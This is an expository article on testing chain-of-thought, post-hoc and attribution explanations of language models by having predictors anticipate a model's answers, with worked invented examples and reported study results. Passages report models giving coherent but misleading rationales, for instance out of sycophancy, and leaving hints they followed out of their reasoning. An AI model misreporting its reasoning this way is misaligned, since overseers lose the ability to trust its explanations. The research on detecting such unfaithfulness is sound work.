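# Chain-of-Thought, Post-Hoc and Attribution Explanations as Aids to Predicting a Language Model's Answers

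## Three kinds of explanation and the test of predicting a model's answers

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. Given a passage and a question, it produces an answer, but nobody can tell why it gave that answer by reading the billions of numbers inside the network. Researchers are therefore interested in explanations, which are short texts or markings meant to show why the model answered as it did. A chain-of-thought rationale is step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before its answer. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that the model writes after its answer. A feature attribution is a list of scores, which a separate method computes, for how much each part of the input influenced the answer.

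One way to test an explanation of a model's answer is to have someone read it and then predict the same model's answer to a related question. The model being studied is the target model, and the person or second model making the prediction is the predictor. The question whose answer is explained is the starter question, and the related one is the follow-up question. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well a predictor can anticipate the target model's answers.

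### One question, explained three ways

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) includes an example from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The question is who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, and the answer is Arthur Woolf. This illustration uses a three-sentence version of the passage. The facts in sentence 2 come from the real passage, and sentences 1 and 3 are invented.

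1. Each stroke of an early steam engine heated and cooled the cylinder, which wasted fuel.
2. In 1804 Arthur Woolf found a way to reduce this loss, and in 1805 he patented his high-pressure compound engine.
3. Woolf's engine burned less coal than its rivals.

To get a chain-of-thought rationale, Hong and Roth instruct the model to think step by step and to fill in a reasoning field before an answer field. In its rationale for this question, the model writes that Woolf patented his engine in 1805, not 1804. To get a post-hoc explanation, they reverse the fields. The model answers "Arthur Woolf" and then writes that the text links Woolf directly to the 1805 patent. The two explanations are so similar that a reader could hardly tell from the wording alone which one came before the answer.

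The attribution comes from keeping the answer "Arthur Woolf" fixed, deleting one sentence from the passage, and measuring the probability the model then assigns to that answer. The probabilities below are invented.

| Sentence removed | Probability of "Arthur Woolf" | Drop from the full passage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | – |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The score is this drop, so sentence 2 ranks highest. This method, called leave-one-out, is the simplest in MExGen, the attribution tool that Hong and Roth use. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) built MExGen for models that write text and described it in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. Instead of the raw probability, they use its logarithm, averaged over the answer's tokens (word pieces). When a company provides only a model's text, not its probabilities, they measure how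 similar the new output is to the original.

The leave-one-out score of 0.50 understates what sentence 2 contributes, because sentence 3 also names Woolf and partly fills the gap when sentence 2 is removed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which deals with this by adding the parts one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each part adds. Suppose the model gives "Arthur Woolf" a probability of 0.10 with no passage, 0.80 with sentence 2 alone and 0.40 with sentence 3 alone, and that sentence 1 never makes a difference. Sentence 2 then adds 0.70 if it is added before sentence 3 and 0.50 if it is added after, an average of 0.60. Sentence 3 adds 0.30 or 0.10, an average of 0.20. The two averages sum to 0.80, which is exactly the difference between the probability with no passage (0.10) and with the full passage (0.90),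 whereas the leave-one-out scores sum to only 0.60.

Lundberg and Lee impose three conditions on the scores. The scores must add up to the output, an absent part must score zero, and if the model changes so that a part contributes more, that part's score must not fall (consistency). They prove that, among methods that describe the output as a sum of effects, only averaging over orders meets all three. This averaging takes a lot of computation because the number of combinations doubles with each added sentence. Practical versions therefore approximate the scores. The MExGen variant of SHAP, for example, varies only a part's near neighbours.

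LIME is slightly older and reaches its scores by another route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many damaged copies of the input with random words missing, record the model's output for each copy, and fit a simple weighted sum to the results, in which the copies closest to the original count most. The weights are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues claim accuracy only near the one input in question, which they call local fidelity. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME and SHAP share the same form:

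predicted output = base value + the scores of the parts that remain

The SHAP scores above give 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 for sentence 3 alone, while the invented model gave 0.40. The scores are approximate, and they are inaccurate where the sentences overlap.

Attribution scores predict how a model's answer to one question will change when parts of the passage it was given are removed. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tests its scores by checking whether they correctly rank the effects of deleting random sets of sentences. For an example passage of 98 sentences, the method needed only 32 copies with sentences deleted, since usually only a handful of sentences matter. The test never involves a different question, so an attribution can pass it perfectly and still give a predictor little idea of what the model will answer next.

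Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish the text that caused an answer from the text that supports it. If the model misread sentence 2 and named the wrong inventor, a search for supporting text would find nothing, but attribution by removal would still identify sentence 2. Someone predicting the model's next mistake needs to know the cause. But somebody has to put the scores into words before a predictor can use them. Hong and Roth do this with fixed templates, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the top-scoring text. In a version for single words, the explanation of the Woolf answer is just the word "Arthur".

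### Why the order of writing matters

A language model produces its output one token at a time, and each token depends on the input and on the tokens already written, never on those still to come. If *x* is the passage with its question, *e* the explanation and *a* the answer, the two orders of writing correspond to two ways of splitting the same joint probability:

- rationale first: P(*e*, *a* | *x*) = P(*e* | *x*) × P(*a* | *x*, *e*)
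- answer first: P(*a*, *e* | *x*) = P(*a* | *x*) × P(*e* | *x*, *a*)

The answer is conditioned on the explanation in the first line but not in the second, so a post-hoc explanation cannot have influenced the answer it justifies. If someone changed the rationale midway to credit the patent to another engineer, the model might name that engineer. The same change to a post-hoc explanation would not affect the answer, because the model has already given it.

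Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) conjectured from this asymmetry, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, that chain-of-thought rationales are more likely than post-hoc explanations to reveal how a model decides, and so should support better predictions. The conjecture is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the formula, which shows only that a rationale can influence the answer. The passage may have determined the answer before the model wrote any reasoning. A post-hoc explanation may also happen to be accurate. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on explanations that models write about themselves, raises doubts about both kinds because models can produce coherent but misleading rationales, for instance out of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

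The same paper cites evidence that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers worse. Because a model may answer differently when it reasons first, an experimenter has to collect the follow-up answers under the same instruction as the explanation. Otherwise, the experiment may test a different behaviour from the one explained.

### From the same input to a different question

The prediction test goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, in which Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers judged explanations by a feeling of knowing a good one when they saw it. They proposed two tasks for people, among other remedies. In forward prediction, which they called forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output for that input. In the counterfactual task, the person also sees the output and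 has to say how the input must change for the model to give some other output.

Explanations in words create a problem for forward prediction called leakage, in which the explanation reveals the answer that the predictor is supposed to work out. Anyone who reads that the text links Arthur Woolf to the 1805 patent knows the model's answer without having understood anything about the model. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested LIME and other methods on students. To avoid leakage, they had people in the forward test study explained examples and then predict outputs for new inputs that came without explanations. They also changed the counterfactual task. Inventing an edit that flips the output is slow, creative work, so they supplied the edited input and asked people to predict the model's output for it.

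Counterfactual prediction now usually means this second version, in which the predictor sees one input, the model's answer and perhaps an explanation, and then predicts the answer to a changed input or a related question. For example, the starter question about Woolf could be followed by "Who patented a high-pressure compound engine in *1804*?" The passage does not answer this, since 1804 is the year of the invention, and SQuAD 2.0 deliberately includes such misleading questions. A predictor who sees only the first answer might well expect "Arthur Woolf" again. The chain-of-thought rationale includes the remark that the year was 1805 and not 1804, which suggests that the target model distinguishes the two dates and will reply that there is no answer. The post-hoc explanation lacks this contrast. The attribution identifies the right sentence, which contains both dates, but does not show how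 the model handles them. The target model might still name Woolf, in which case the rationale would have misled the predictor.

Chen and colleagues applied counterfactual prediction to free-form explanations by language models. They tested explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models, and had the same models write the follow-up questions. Since then researchers have varied both the follow-ups and the predictors. For example, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) follow up on a patient's record with another from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, and all their predictors are language models. This departs from the original proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim, who offered the prediction tasks as experiments with real people on simplified problems. They thought tests without people were most appropriate for methods that human experiments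 had already validated. Language models are cheaper than human participants and do not tire, but how much an explanation improves their predictions shows how much it would help people only if both use explanations in the same way.

### Two phases and a subtraction

A predictor who gets 71 out of 100 follow-up answers right after reading explanations has not necessarily learned anything from them. Most capable models answer most easy questions correctly, so someone who knows the subject can often predict their answers without an explanation. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only when predictors could see the explanations, and only on follow-ups to which the explanation implied an answer. Hase and Bansal had already shown how to isolate the explanation's effect with a two-phase test.

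In Phase 1 the predictor sees the starter question, the target model's answer to it and the follow-up question, and predicts the target model's answer to the follow-up. In Phase 2 the predictor sees all of this again together with the explanation, and predicts again. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, an earlier paper than their comparison of all three kinds, ran the two phases with people as well as language models. They called the target model a robot and told participants to predict the robot's answer, whatever they themselves believed. The score in both phases is agreement with what the target model actually answered, right or wrong. Then comes the subtraction:

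prediction gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a predictor gets 62 of 100 follow-ups right in Phase 1 and 71 in Phase 2, a gain of 9 percentage points. The explanations might have corrected 15 wrong predictions and made 6 right ones wrong, or they might have corrected 9 and made none wrong. The gain is the same in both cases, but a reader who must rely on a single explanation would much prefer the second.

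The gain also depends on how much room Phase 1 leaves. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest improvement still possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For the predictor above, the normalised gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.24. A stronger predictor whose accuracy rises from 90% to 94% gains only 4 points, but its normalised gain is 0.04 ÷ 0.10 = 0.40. The two measures rank these results in opposite orders, so comparing studies requires knowing which measure each one reports. When the answers are phrases rather than yes or no, accuracy also needs a definition. Hong and Roth's comparison of all three kinds of explanation uses exact matches and, more leniently, word overlap.

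Prediction accuracy also has a ceiling, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs. If the target model gives its usual answer four times in five and the experimenter records a single run, even a predictor who knows the model perfectly will be right only 80 per cent of the time on average.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what determined the target model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers should keep the two apart because either can occur without the other. They worried that a judge shown a forecast of reoffending might mistake a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the real reason behind the forecast. They proposed treating faithfulness as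 a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results vary with the task and the model.

An explanation is useful if it helps a reader do something, and prediction gain measures one such use. An example from Chen and colleagues shows that a useful explanation can be implausible. A model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. The explanation is false, and a reader who thinks of penguins will not be convinced. But if the model then answers that penguins can fly, the explanation would have helped the reader predict that answer.

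Researchers disagree about how closely an explanation's faithfulness is related to its usefulness for prediction. Mayne and colleagues base their measure on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers on related inputs, so they treat a gain in prediction as evidence of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation may not help, since a printout of the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to a human predictor. Hong and Roth, in the study with the robot, ask whether explanations help people predict even if they are not strictly faithful. On their reading, a gain shows that an explanation is useful but not whether it is faithful, because the predictor may have learned about the subject rather than the model.

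## What better prediction can and cannot show about faithfulness

### From faithfulness to prediction and back

Mayne and colleagues illustrate the link between faithfulness and prediction with a model that gives different heart disease diagnoses to two patients whose records differ only in age. Age must have made the difference, so a faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should mention it, and a reader of that explanation can expect the second diagnosis to differ. More generally, a faithful explanation reveals the criteria the target model uses. If the model applies the same criteria to similar questions, a reader who knows them should predict its answers better.

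Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed existing tests of faithfulness and identified three assumptions behind them. The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Tests that compare the answers an explanation implies with the answers the model gives rely on the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is a strong claim, since two pupils can get the same sums right by different methods. Tests of feature attributions often add a linearity assumption, that the parts of an input contribute independently, which fails for the two sentences that both name Arthur Woolf. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether any of the three assumptions is true.

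Even if they are, the argument runs from faithfulness to better prediction, whereas an experimenter observes better prediction and wants to infer faithfulness. Treating faithfulness as all or nothing for simplicity, Bayes' rule gives the strength of that inference:

odds of faithfulness after a gain = odds before × P(gain | faithful) ÷ P(gain | unfaithful)

If unfaithful explanations would raise prediction accuracy almost as often as faithful ones, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a gain in accuracy is very weak evidence that the explanations are faithful.

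The result also depends on who is predicting. Chen and colleagues describe simulatability as a special case of faithfulness. They write that researchers usually test faithfulness by trying to train a model to predict the target's outputs from its explanations, and that simulatability adds the requirement that the predictor be human. On this view, every prediction test measures faithfulness relative to a restricted set of predictors. An explanation in Finnish might greatly improve the predictions of a reader who knows Finnish and not help one who doesn't, although it is equally faithful in both cases.

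Jacovi and Goldberg, who are more sceptical, argue that people's performance with explanations is no evidence of faithfulness. In their extreme hypothetical case, an explanation system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights more and therefore do better at their task, but the highlights never show what the model relied on. These users are deciding whether to accept an answer rather than predicting the next one, but such highlights could also help with prediction. If a model tends to make several mistakes on the same passage, highlighted punctuation would lead a predictor to expect another wrong answer to a yes-or-no question.

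### Gains without faithfulness

Real explanations can improve predictions simply by drawing attention to facts about the passage, such as the dates in the rationale about Arthur Woolf. A predictor who had overlooked the difference between the dates would, after reading the rationale, expect any competent model to find no answer to the question about 1804, and would usually be right. The prediction would improve just as much if the target model had ignored the dates and reached its answer in some other way.

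Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, raise the related objection that it is difficult to ensure that people predict from the explanation and not from their own knowledge of the world. Subtracting the accuracy that predictors achieve without the explanation corrects for knowledge they use in both phases, but not for knowledge they recall only because of the explanation. Madsen and colleagues prefer tests without a predictor. For example, they prompt a model that has rejected a job applicant to edit the CV so that it would accept the applicant, and then submit the edited CV in a new session. If the model now accepts the applicant, the explanation passes. This only works for explanations that make a checkable claim about a particular input. Most chain-of-thought rationales and post-hoc explanations do not, and Madsen and colleagues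 see no reason to trust them more than the explanations that can be checked.

A prediction test can be designed to meet the objection. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to write rationales from which another model can predict their answers. For part of this work, they select follow-up questions on which the target model and the predictor disagree about the correct answer. A predictor that simply answers each question itself will then tend to mispredict the target model's answer, so it has to use the rationale. However, a gain on these questions is weak evidence of how large the gain would be on ordinary ones. If the target model's answers vary from run to run, selecting for disagreement also favours questions it happened to answer unusually, and no explanation could have predicted those chance answers.

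Some gains depend more on the predictor's weaknesses than on the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured how often their predictors expected the target model to change its answer when it actually kept it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made this mistake 35.4% of the time without explanations and 18.2% of the time with them. For Google's stronger Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 17.2% to 11.8%. They conclude that explanations correct predictors' errors, and that accuracy with the explanation is therefore a better guide to faithfulness than the difference in accuracy with and without it. But an explanation might remove this bias just by making the target model's first answer seem well founded, whatever reasons it contains.

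The weaker predictors also gained more. Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, improved by 11.9 points from 65.0%, while Gemini 3 Flash improved by 4.8 points from 79.4%. Qwen3-32B's gain was also larger as a share of the improvement still possible, at 34% against 23%. Explanations from the same target models therefore look less faithful when the predictor is better.

Scores also depend on which follow-up questions are counted. Chen and colleagues dropped the follow-ups to which an explanation implied no answer, which left between 53% and 59% of them on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. An explanation that implies answers to only a few questions can still score well on those few, so Chen and colleagues also report its generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions it covers. For instance, "Humans do not consume meat" covers a more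 varied set of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork".

Deciding what an explanation covers requires judgement. When one model compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, the people judging its explanation disagreed about whether it implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by using nearby records from the same dataset as follow-ups, whether or not the explanation covers them. They also criticise follow-ups that change one factor at a time, because these cannot show whether an explanation captures how several factors interact.

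### Separating the parts of a gain

Control conditions can rule out some of these alternatives. Suppose a predictor tries the same follow-up questions under four conditions, starting from what it sees in Phase 1. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What the predictor sees in addition | Accuracy | Rise over the row above | What the rise estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60% | – | – |
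| random evidence | 64% | 4 points | the effect of extra text in the form of an explanation |
| another model's explanation | 76% | 12 points | relevant information about the task, and about habits the two models share |
| the target model's own explanation | 80% | 4 points | model-specific information |

Comparing only the first and last conditions gives a gain of 20 points. The other two conditions show that 16 of these points do not require an explanation from the target model.

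A control for attributions could put a random sentence from the passage into the same template as a real attribution. Hong and Roth include a baseline with random features. If random evidence raises accuracy, the predictor may have benefited from rereading part of the passage, or from a prompt that made it more careful. A fairer control for a fluent rationale would be irrelevant text of the same length and style.

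To isolate model-specific information, Mayne and colleagues replace the target model's explanation with one from a model in a different family (a series of related models, such as Gemini 3). The substitute must come from a model that gave the same answer to the starter question, since it would otherwise support a different answer. They also exclude predictors from either model's family, which might favour explanations by their relatives. Hong and Roth have made similar exchanges, and both studies found a modest advantage for the model's own explanations. Mayne and colleagues take their result as evidence that models have knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

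That interpretation requires the two explanations to be equally well written. If the other model explains things more clearly, the last 4 points understate the model-specific information. If it explains them badly, some of the 4 points reflect better writing. Mayne and colleagues reduce this second problem by including substitute explanations from stronger models. Requiring both models to give the same first answer is a separate problem, because the questions they agree on may be the ones on which they reason most alike.

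The 4 points also do not measure how much of the explanation is faithful. Two models trained on similar text may decide a question in the same way. Each model's faithful explanation would then fit the other model too, so the last rise would be zero, and accurate information about the target model would appear in the row above. Conversely, the last rise could include clues unrelated to the model's reasons. For example, if a model rambles when it is unsure, its style alone could help someone predict its next answer.

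The three rises necessarily add up to 20, but attributing them to three separate causes assumes that the effects are additive. Extra text might add 4 points when it is irrelevant and nothing when the predictor has something useful to read. Measuring the small differences reliably also takes many questions. Suppose that on 10% of questions the target model's own explanation leads to a correct prediction and the other model's leads to a wrong one, and that the reverse happens on 6%. The standard error of the 4-point difference is then about 1.3 points with 1,000 questions and about 4 points with 100, so with 100 questions the advantage could easily be chance.

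The 60% baseline already includes whatever the predictor learned from the target model's first answer. Mayne and colleagues measured this contribution by adding a condition in which the predictor sees only the follow-up question. The contribution was large for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that almost always chooses the same one of two answers, so a predictor can learn a lot about it from one answer without an explanation.

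As another control, Chen and colleagues checked that their test could recognise a bad explanation by making a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision, the share of covered follow-up questions that the predictor gets right, fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect this kind of bad explanation. Invented reasons for the answer the model did choose are much harder to detect, and better prediction is most likely to be mistaken for faithfulness in that case.

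### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Leakage is worst when the predictor has to predict the same answer that the explanation justifies. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) devised a correction for this case in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They used two collections of human-written explanations, CoS-E for multiple-choice commonsense questions and e-SNLI for judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. By their estimate, about 85% of the explanations in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI gave the answer away. They did not consider this a fault in an explanation, so they designed the correction to account for leakage without discarding the explanations that leak.

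The predictor is a language model trained on the target model's answers. During training it sometimes received only the input or only the explanation, so it learned to work from either alone. The calculation then has four steps.

1. The predictor predicts each answer three times: from the input and the explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone.
2. An explanation counts as leaking if the predictor gets the answer right from the explanation alone.
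3. Within the leaking group and within the non-leaking group, the experimenter averages the change in correctness from adding the explanation to the input.
4. The final score is the plain average of the two group results, however many explanations each group contains.

Let *c*(*x*, *e*) be 1 if the prediction from input *x* and explanation *e* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *c*(*x*) be the same for the input alone. With *n*₀ non-leaking and *n*₁ leaking explanations, the leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, is:

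- LAS₀ = (1/*n*₀) × the sum of *c*(*x*, *e*) − *c*(*x*) over the non-leaking explanations
- LAS₁ = (1/*n*₁) × the sum of *c*(*x*, *e*) − *c*(*x*) over the leaking explanations
- LAS = ½ × (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

The following table applies this to 100 invented explanations.

| Group | Explanations | Right from input alone | Right from input and explanation | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaking | 80 | 60 | 76 | 16 ÷ 80 = +0.20 |
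| non-leaking | 20 | 11 | 9 | −2 ÷ 20 = −0.10 |

The ordinary prediction gain is 85% − 71%, or 14 points. The LAS is only ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 5 points, because the explanations raised accuracy by 20 points when they gave the answer away but lowered it by 10 points when they did not.

Correcting for leakage could reverse a ranking in the real data. On the everyday-knowledge questions, the predictor got 92.3% of one model's answers right when given justifications the model wrote after answering. With human explanations, it got 90.1% of people's answers right. But most of the model's apparent advantage came from leakage. The LAS was 14.7 points for the human explanations and −1.3 for the model's, with 95% confidence intervals of about 4 points either side.

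Because the LAS weights the two groups equally, each prediction in the smaller group has a larger effect on the score. In the invented example, one more correct prediction in the non-leaking group raises the LAS by 2.5 points, compared with 0.6 in the leaking group. If 97 of the 100 explanations leaked, each of the remaining three predictions could change the score by almost 17 points.

Whether an explanation is classed as leaking also depends on what the predictor can work out. Three authors did the predictor's task themselves on 600 examples, and they could infer the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the trained model had classed as non-leaking. The test does not distinguish between stating an answer and giving a good reason for it. For example, "If you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" leaks the answer "exhaustion", but it also supplies a reason.

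Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations and found that the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. People who judge explanations by how good they sound may therefore be favoring those that reveal the answer.

Asking a different follow-up question avoids most of the problem, as Chen and colleagues point out, but some leakage can remain. Two questions about the same passage may share an answer, or a long rationale may mention the second answer. In experiments with disguised labels, an explanation can also leak what a label means, so these experiments need a separate baseline. LAS does not address the Woolf problem, because an explanation that points out an overlooked fact without leaking the answer still gets credit for it.

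### Faithful explanations that do not help

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork. But it answered no when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there. The reason GPT-4 gave applies directly to the second question, so this failed prediction is strong evidence against the explanation.

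Predicting a model's answer often requires information that its explanation does not contain. Suppose a model explains an answer by writing that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader will expect it to answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. If the model wrongly believes that pigs are not omnivores, it will answer no, which is consistent with its explanation. Chen and colleagues recognise this problem but tell predictors to fill such gaps with human knowledge, because probing the model's beliefs for every question would take too long. Some of the errors they count against explanations may therefore be the model's factual mistakes.

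A gain can also be small because the target model's answers are partly random, which limits how accurately they can be predicted. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two target models by calculating how well a predictor would do if it always named the model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, this predictor would achieve 77.8% of the improvement that perfect accuracy would bring, while the explanations achieved 35.6%. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness thus accounts for about a third of the shortfall from perfect accuracy for Qwen and about a seventh for Gemma. The rest may be due to unfaithfulness, but it also includes any relevant information that a faithful explanation left out or that the predictors failed to use.

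The format of an explanation can affect how much it helps people predict a model's answers. With Hong and Roth's templates, quoting the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 13.8 points on average. Adding the most influential words to the same sentence reduced that gain to 8.6 points. The longer explanation contained everything in the shorter one, so a loss of faithfulness probably didn't cause the smaller gain.

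An incomplete explanation is harder to distinguish from an unfaithful one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a model's computation is spread across its whole network, so a few sentences must leave most of it out.

Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease from chest pain and age, but its explanation mentions only chest pain. The explanation is true but incomplete. It will help a reader predict what happens when the chest pain changes, but not when the age changes, and it may mislead a reader who assumes that an unmentioned factor does not matter. If the model had written that *only* chest pain mattered, the explanation would have been false. A reader who concludes from both versions that age does not matter will get the same prediction score with each, so the score does not show whether the explanation was incomplete or false. High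 accuracy does not rule out an omission either, because, as Zaman and Srivastava note, a rationale can be detailed enough for an observer to reproduce the model's answer and still leave out something that influenced it.

Researchers tested whether selectivity could explain why models leave hints out of their rationales. A hint is a suggested answer that an experimenter adds to a question to see whether a model that follows it will say so. If a model omits the hint only because it has to be selective, it should mention the hint in some of its rationales when it answers the same question many times. The researchers generated 128 responses per question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Google's small Gemma 3 4B had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 rationales, while two Llama models from Meta stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in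 a pattern of black squares, more attempts made little difference, so selectivity is a less convincing explanation for those omissions.

The 90% figure is also less reassuring than it looks. If a model mentions a hint with probability *p* in each attempt, and *p* is the same for every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶. This reaches 90% when *p* is only about 13%. Someone who reads a single rationale, as most users do, would then learn about the professor roughly one time in eight.

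## Studies with people as predictors

The first careful experiments with human predictors tested feature attributions, on target models much simpler than today's language models.

### Film reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal trained one small neural network to classify excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another to predict from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and excluded three. Ten of the remaining 29 took a second test with new data and a new kind of explanation, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

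Each test used one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed the five words or personal details with the largest scores. Anchor gave a rule, such as that a certain review would almost always be classified as positive if it contained the word "bittersweet". Decision Boundary showed a series of edits that reversed the output. Prototype showed a similar example that the network had learned to compare new inputs with. Composite combined the other four.

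In the forward test, the students studied 16 inputs with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions for the new inputs. In the counterfactual test, they predicted outputs for edited inputs, first without explanations and then with them. Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the network was wrong on half of them, so students could not score well just by giving the correct answers.

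The table gives the students' accuracy without explanations and the prediction gain for each method in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two results columns and the last two group the same responses differently.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (accuracy) | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
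| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on income records and Prototype in the counterfactual test. Twenty comparisons at the 5% level would produce one such result on average even if no explanation had any effect, so the evidence for these two gains is fairly weak. But the intervals are so wide that a real gain of 5 points could easily have gone undetected. LIME may have done better on income records because every record has the same fields, so what a student learns from one applies to the next, whereas two film reviews may have few words in common.

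Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations. However, no group went through both rounds without explanations, and in the forward test the students also got a second look at the 16 examples. Some students said that by the time they had to predict, they struggled to remember what they had learned.

The students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 in answer to the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" On film reviews they gave LIME the highest average rating, 4.78, although it raised their accuracy by only 1 point. Composite came second on income records with 5.10 and raised accuracy by 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal estimated how much more likely students were to predict correctly when they rated an explanation 5 rather than 4. The 95% interval ran from −2.9 to 5.2 points for film reviews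 and from −2.6 to 5.3 for income records. They found no evidence that ratings were related to accuracy, though a weak relationship is possible.

One example shows how a sensible-looking explanation can fail to help. The network rated as positive a review that began "A bittersweet film", and the students had to predict its output after several words were changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it did not cover the edited version. LIME gave all the words tiny scores, which suggested that no edit would matter much, but the output changed to negative. Only 7 of 13 predictions made with explanations were right, and no method improved on the students' first attempts.

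### Fake hotel reviews

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave people a better chance to learn how a model behaves by letting them experiment with it. The target models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are about 60% accurate at this task, so participants could not predict the models' answers well just by judging the reviews themselves. One model was a logistic regression, which adds up a fixed weight for each word and was 87.8% accurate. The other was BERT, an early Google language model, which was 89.8% accurate after training on the task.

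Arora and colleagues recruited 173 participants on Amazon's crowdworking site Mechanical Turk. Each spent about 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, participants guessed the model's verdict, then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence in that verdict without changing the experience described. They could see the effect of every edit. During training, most groups also saw highlights on the words that an attribution method had scored highly. A test review without highlights followed every second training review, so that participants would not forget what they had learned. For each target model, a separate control group did the same tasks without ever seeing highlights, which rules out practice as an explanation for any difference.

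The control groups correctly guessed 53.1% of the logistic regression model's predictions and 57.1% of BERT's. The table shows how the other groups differed from them, in percentage points with 95% intervals. A participant "flipped" a review if their edits reversed the model's prediction.

| Target model | Explanation during training | Accuracy of guesses | Test reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
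| logistic regression | the model's own word weights | +2.3 (−2.1 to 6.7) | +2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |
| BERT | LIME | 0.0 (−5.5 to 5.4) | −4.4 (−12.5 to 3.7) |
| BERT | integrated gradients | −1.2 (−9.9 to 3.1) | +1.2 (−6.7 to 9.1) |
| BERT | word weights from a simple imitation of BERT | +3.4 (−2.0 to 8.8) | +7.3 (−0.8 to 15.4) |
| BERT | the imitation's weights and a list of 40 telling words | −1.7 (−6.9 to 3.6) | +18.7 (10.8 to 26.6) |

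Integrated gradients, an attribution method, adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. For the simple imitation, Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to reproduce BERT's verdicts on about 13,700 other reviews.

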